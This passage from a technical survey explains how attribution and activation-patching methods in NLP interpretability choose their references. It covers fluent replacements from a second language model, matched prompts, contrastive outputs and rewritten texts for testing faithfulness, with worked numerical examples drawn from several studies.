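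Madsen and colleagues describe an advantage of their own design, so an independent comparison with other references would be stronger evidence. The advantage is also limited to people who adopt the model. Steerling-8B's developers report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

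## Text: fluent replacements and matched prompts

A filler replaces a word with something people never write. Using another word instead keeps the reference in ordinary language. A language model can supply words that fit the context, or the user can write a second text that differs from the original in one fact.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed a method that scores one token at a time:

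1. Replace the token with a mask and run BERT, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of belonging there.
2. Put each candidate into the gap in turn and run the explained model on the resulting text.
3. Average the outputs, weighting each one by its candidate's probability.
4. Subtract this average from the output for the original text.

Only BERT receives the mask, so the explained model is always given complete sentences. Kim and colleagues average probabilities, convert the average to log-odds, and then subtract.

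One of their examples is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment model rates as favourable with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which would give the comma a score of about 2.5 in base-2 log-odds, although a comma expresses no opinion. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" would give 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 here, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

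Kim and colleagues compared their method with padding on SST-2, where people have labelled individual words as positive, neutral or negative. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with the new method and 0.175 with padding. In another comparison, the ten highest-scoring tokens in favourable reviews included 72% of the positive words with the new method and 64% with padding. The labels reflect how people read the words, which may differ from how the model uses them, but they do not depend on either method.

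Another test replaced the top-scoring tokens and measured how quickly the prediction fell. The method, called input marginalization, did slightly better than padding or unknown-word tokens. However, BERT supplied the replacements in both the test and the method, so the two define a missing token the same way, as in several of the image experiments.

### What a word adds to its context

Suppose a model rates the review "The film was good", and a language model offers three words for the last position:

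| Word in the gap | Output of the explained model | Probability | Probability after "I loved it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| bad | −4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| fine | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The average output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so "good" scores 4 − 1 = 3. If the review begins with "I loved it", the average rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.02 × (−4) + 0.08 × 1 = 3.6, so "good" scores 4 − 3.6 = 0.4.

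The explained model has not changed. In this example, its output does not depend on "I loved it", so those words score 0 whatever replaces them. The output of 4 comes entirely from "good", but the scores add up to 0.4. The scores measure what each word adds to the rest of the text, and the language model determines how much the rest already implies.

A predictable word therefore tends to score close to zero, while a surprising one can score far from it. If the second review had ended in "bad", that word would have scored −4 − 3.6 = −7.6. The average score, weighted by the language model's probability for each word, is always zero. In the first context, for example, "good" scores 3, "bad" −5 and "fine" 0, so the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.

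Sometimes it is right to compare a word with its likely replacements. A doctor's note may list symptoms that point to pneumonia and then name the diagnosis. To learn whether the name gave the model anything beyond the symptoms, a hospital should compare "pneumonia" with what would probably have appeared in its place. In a smaller example from Kim and colleagues, "bit" softens the word "disappointing". Only with their method did "bit" count against a negative rating, which they attribute to the stronger words, such as "very", that could have replaced it.

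The same property is a serious fault when the user is looking for a shortcut. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from the hospital's name, which always follows the same letterhead. The language model that supplies the replacements then predicts the name with near certainty, so the name scores about zero, even though putting in another hospital's name would change the output. A mask would be a better reference here.

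Words that span several tokens have this problem in almost any text. Given "un" and "table", the missing piece "forget" is easy to guess, so each piece of "unforgettable" may score close to zero. Kim and colleagues' method can avoid this by replacing several tokens together, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Replacing many words at once

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use fluent replacements to explain models that predict the next token. Their method starts with random scores and improves them step by step:

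1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
2. Record how far the probability of the explained next token falls.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others. If the probability falls by d, the change is ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)), or about 1.1 for a fall of 0.5.
4. Repeat until the explained token stays among the model's top three predictions when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced.

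ReAGent then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers rank the tokens, but they don't show whether a token raised or lowered the output, or by how much. The total is 1 even for a text that hardly affects the prediction.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to complete pairs such as Tennessee and Nashville despite a distracting sentence in between. The other tasks used short stories and biographies. ReAGent beat seven other attribution methods in 17 of 18 averages across tasks or models. In the Nashville example, it picked out "Tennessee" and "city", while integrated gradients also credited the distracting sentence.

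It is less clear that the fluent replacements are responsible for these results. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For all six models, this gave better results on their version of comprehensiveness, which measures how much the predictions change when high-scoring tokens are damaged. The clearest benefit of fluent text in this experiment was speed. RoBERTa's replacements took an average of 108 to 364 updates, depending on the model, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random ones. The test damages tokens by setting some of the numbers in their embeddings to zero, so it can't show which replacements best explain the model's behaviour on natural text.

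### The influence of the second model

Input marginalization can require many runs of the explained model. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so scoring a 20-token text would take about 610,000 runs, compared with 21 for masking each token in turn. Kim and colleagues therefore drop unlikely candidates. Keeping those with a probability above 1 in 100,000 leaves an average of 791 per position, and the scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 leaves 33 candidates per position, or about 660 runs for the 20-token text, and the correlation is still 0.993.

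The second model's biases are harder to remove. Kim and colleagues explained one BERT classifier using several sources of candidate words, including ordinary BERT and a copy trained further on film reviews. With the copy, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. Kim and colleagues consider the lower scores more reasonable because these words are weak evidence of whether a review is favourable. But the classifier stayed the same, so the fall is not evidence about it. The copy has learned to expect such words in a review, and this alone would lower their scores.

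Attribution scores can hide a bias that both models share. If a language model gives "she" a probability near 1 after "the nurse said", then "she" will score close to zero, even if the explained model treats women and men differently. Replacing "she" with "he" would test for that difference directly.

### Matched prompts

Swapping "she" for "he" produces a matched prompt, a fluent text that differs from the original only in the fact under study. The user chooses the comparison, so no second model is needed. Matched prompts play roughly the same role for text as exons from a contrasting class did for RNA splicing, and they follow the advice to change only what one cares about.

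"The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" are a matched pair. Both are grammatical and should be completed with a city, Paris for the first and Rome for the second. For methods that compare the texts position by position, both also need the same number of tokens so that the later words line up. The number of tokens in each name depends on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the user has to check that the counts match.

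Attribution to individual words adds little here, because the shared words score zero and the name of the landmark gets the whole of f(x) − f(r), which can be calculated from two runs of the model. Those runs don't show where inside the model the difference arises.

Activation patching addresses this question. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

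1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the values of one component with the saved ones.

The component might be one layer's output at one token. If the patched run moves the answer towards Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt named. With f as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the size of the effect is

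effect = [f(patched) − f(r)] / [f(x) − f(r)]

Suppose f is 3 for the Eiffel Tower, −2 for the Colosseum and 1 for the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, so patching this component restores 60% of the difference.

The denominator is the total that attribution scores split up, but the effects of different components need not add up to 1. If information passes through one layer and then another, patching either one alone may restore the whole answer. Each effect is like the term in a Shapley calculation where that component switches first.

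### Random noise or a real word

Some researchers make the reference for patching by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this to replacing those words with similar ones. They patched groups of five neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak was barely visible with replaced words. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

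In some arithmetic tasks, noise gave the weaker peak instead of the stronger one. So the comparison shows that the choice of reference affects the result, but not which reference is right.

Zhang and Nanda's second experiment gives more evidence about the cause. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that copy the answer. On 500 unaltered prompts of this kind, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to the new answer in the same pattern. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other.

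Zhang and Nanda then restored the components that direct these heads. This recovered the full difference between the logits after a word replacement but only about half of it after noise, probably because the noise had also disturbed other parts of the model. They call the evidence tentative and recommend replacing words whenever a suitable match exists.

They also advise against measuring patching effects as probabilities. With the names swapped, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of the two heads known to reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. Here, a reference output near zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, makes negative effects harder to see.

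### What both prompts share

The choice of matched prompt also determines which components patching can find. In the sentence about John and Mary, changing the second "John" revealed few of the heads that copy the answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the earlier names instead, nearly every version of patching found all three heads.

A comparison between matched prompts leaves out whatever they have in common. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both call for a city, so a component that favours city names in general behaves much the same in both runs, and patching it has little effect even if it is important for the task. Leaving out such components helps when studying how the model distinguishes Paris from Rome, but studying why it names a city at all requires another pair, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is very".

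### Contrasting two outputs

Subtracting the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris" requires choosing which outputs to compare, which is separate from choosing the prompt. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, change only the output. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation typically highlights "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". To explain why the model predicts "barking" instead of "crying", they attribute the difference between the two logits, and "dog" stands out. For "barking" instead of "walking", "stop" stands out.

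Explaining a contrast between two outputs does not change the reference. Yin and Neubig's erasure method still replaces words with zeros, and gradient × input implicitly uses zeros too. Suppose the logits of "barking" and "crying" are 7 and 5 for the sentence, and 1 and 2 for a reference made of filler. An additive method that explains "barking" alone divides 7 − 1 = 6 among the input words. For the contrast, it divides (7 − 5) − (1 − 2) = 3. One of those 3 points comes from the filler, where the logit of "crying" is 1 higher than that of "barking", so the user still needs to know the output at the reference.

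Yin and Neubig tested the contrasts on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". For most methods and measures, the contrasts ranked the grammatically relevant word, "Katherine" in this pair, higher than ordinary explanations did. A linguist would want this result, although GPT-2 might predict the right word for other reasons.

In a second study, ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input, and 65.6% with the version of gradient × input that contrasts two words. The improvement was statistically significant but small.

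### Recent uses

In *What's in a Name?* (2026), Mo, Yang and colleagues used matched names to test whether language models know individual drugs or guess from the endings of their names, such as the "-cillin" in "ampicillin", which marks a class of antibiotics. They replaced the stem ("dimicillin"), the ending, or both ("dimiglimto") with invented syllables of similar length. Then they measured the probability that the model assigned to the drug's correct definition, or to treating the drug as real.

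The difference between the real name and the fully invented one has three parts: the gain from the real ending alone, the gain from the real stem alone, and a remainder that appears only when both are present. A Shapley value would split this remainder equally between the stem and the ending. Reporting it separately is more useful here because it indicates whether the model recognises the drug itself.

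For 120 of 653 drugs in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 206 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the name's ending accounted for the largest share of the difference between the real name and an invented one when the models chose between definitions. For many other drugs (384 in OLMo and 250 in Qwen), the model's output barely differed between the two names, so Mo and colleagues did not divide the difference into shares. This is a sensible precaution, since dividing by a total near zero can produce huge, meaningless scores.

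Mo and colleagues then used patching to trace the effect of the endings, inserting internal values from names with a real ending into runs on fully invented names. The effects were strongest at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the end of the prompt in later layers.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models prepare a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. One prompt ended its first line with "fright", and its partner used a different rhyme. They inserted values from the partner's run at either the rhyming word or the line break, then checked which rhyme the model produced.

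In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the partner prompt's rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, while patching the rhyming word worked well. A simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break in all three models, so the information was present there even though only Gemma used it. The main results rest on five pairs of prompts.

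*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) patches groups of positions in Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek model. One group covers the question "Is the author in the wrong?" and the instructions after it. Another covers line breaks and similar tokens, and includes punctuation for DeepSeek but not for Gemma. The two models' results for this second group could therefore differ partly because of which positions were chosen.

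### Testing attributions with rewritten texts

Fluent replacements can also serve to test attribution scores. Tests that delete or mask the top-scoring words give next-token models text unlike anything in their training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, have a second model, the editor, rewrite those words instead:

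1. The explained model labels a text, for example as a favourable review.
2. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour this label over the runner-up.
3. The editor receives the text with the top 10% of tokens masked, and fills the gaps to suit the runner-up label.
4. If the explained model keeps its label, the procedure masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

An attribution method is better if less masking is needed to change the label. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh applied the attribution methods to Gemma-2b, both in a version trained for each task and in a general version that follows instructions. The three editors were two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion.

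An altered text counted as out of distribution if the explained model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. The table shows the share of altered film reviews that were out of distribution when the length of the gradient determined which tokens to replace.

| Replacement | Model trained on reviews | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor: Pythia 1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Editor: Pythia 2.8B | 0.4% | 2.6% |
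| Editor: GPT-J | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Deleted tokens | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Unknown-word tokens | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Mask tokens | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Tokens hidden from the model's attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |

For the general model, the rewritten texts are clearly closer to normal language. The other model's low figures are harder to interpret. A review full of mask tokens is not natural text, so 0.0% probably means that training on labels has made the model's likelihoods unreliable for detecting strange input. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh likewise cite evidence that such training makes models less sensitive to changes of style.

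The choice of editor had little effect on the ranking of attribution methods. For the general model, however, rankings based on deleting or masking words often differed from each other and from those based on the editors. Testing a general chatbot's attributions by masking words could therefore lead to a different conclusion than testing them by rewriting words.

With the smallest editor and the model trained on film reviews, ranking by gradient length required masking an average of 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking. Integrated gradients needed 45.7%, slightly more than the random ranking, but it used a zero vector as the reference and only five points along the line, far fewer than the usual minimum of about 20, so this is weak evidence against the method in general. For the general model, the best result on film reviews with the same editor was 40.8%, compared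 with 44.8% for a random ranking. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking.

The editor can also change a label without replacing the words that produced it. If an attribution method wrongly highlights "very" in "a very good film", the editor can write "a not good film". The label changes and the method gets credit, although "good" is still there. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may exploit shortcuts in the explained model. A low masking percentage is therefore better evidence when the rewritten texts no longer contain the words the method ranked highest, which can be checked quickly by reading a sample.
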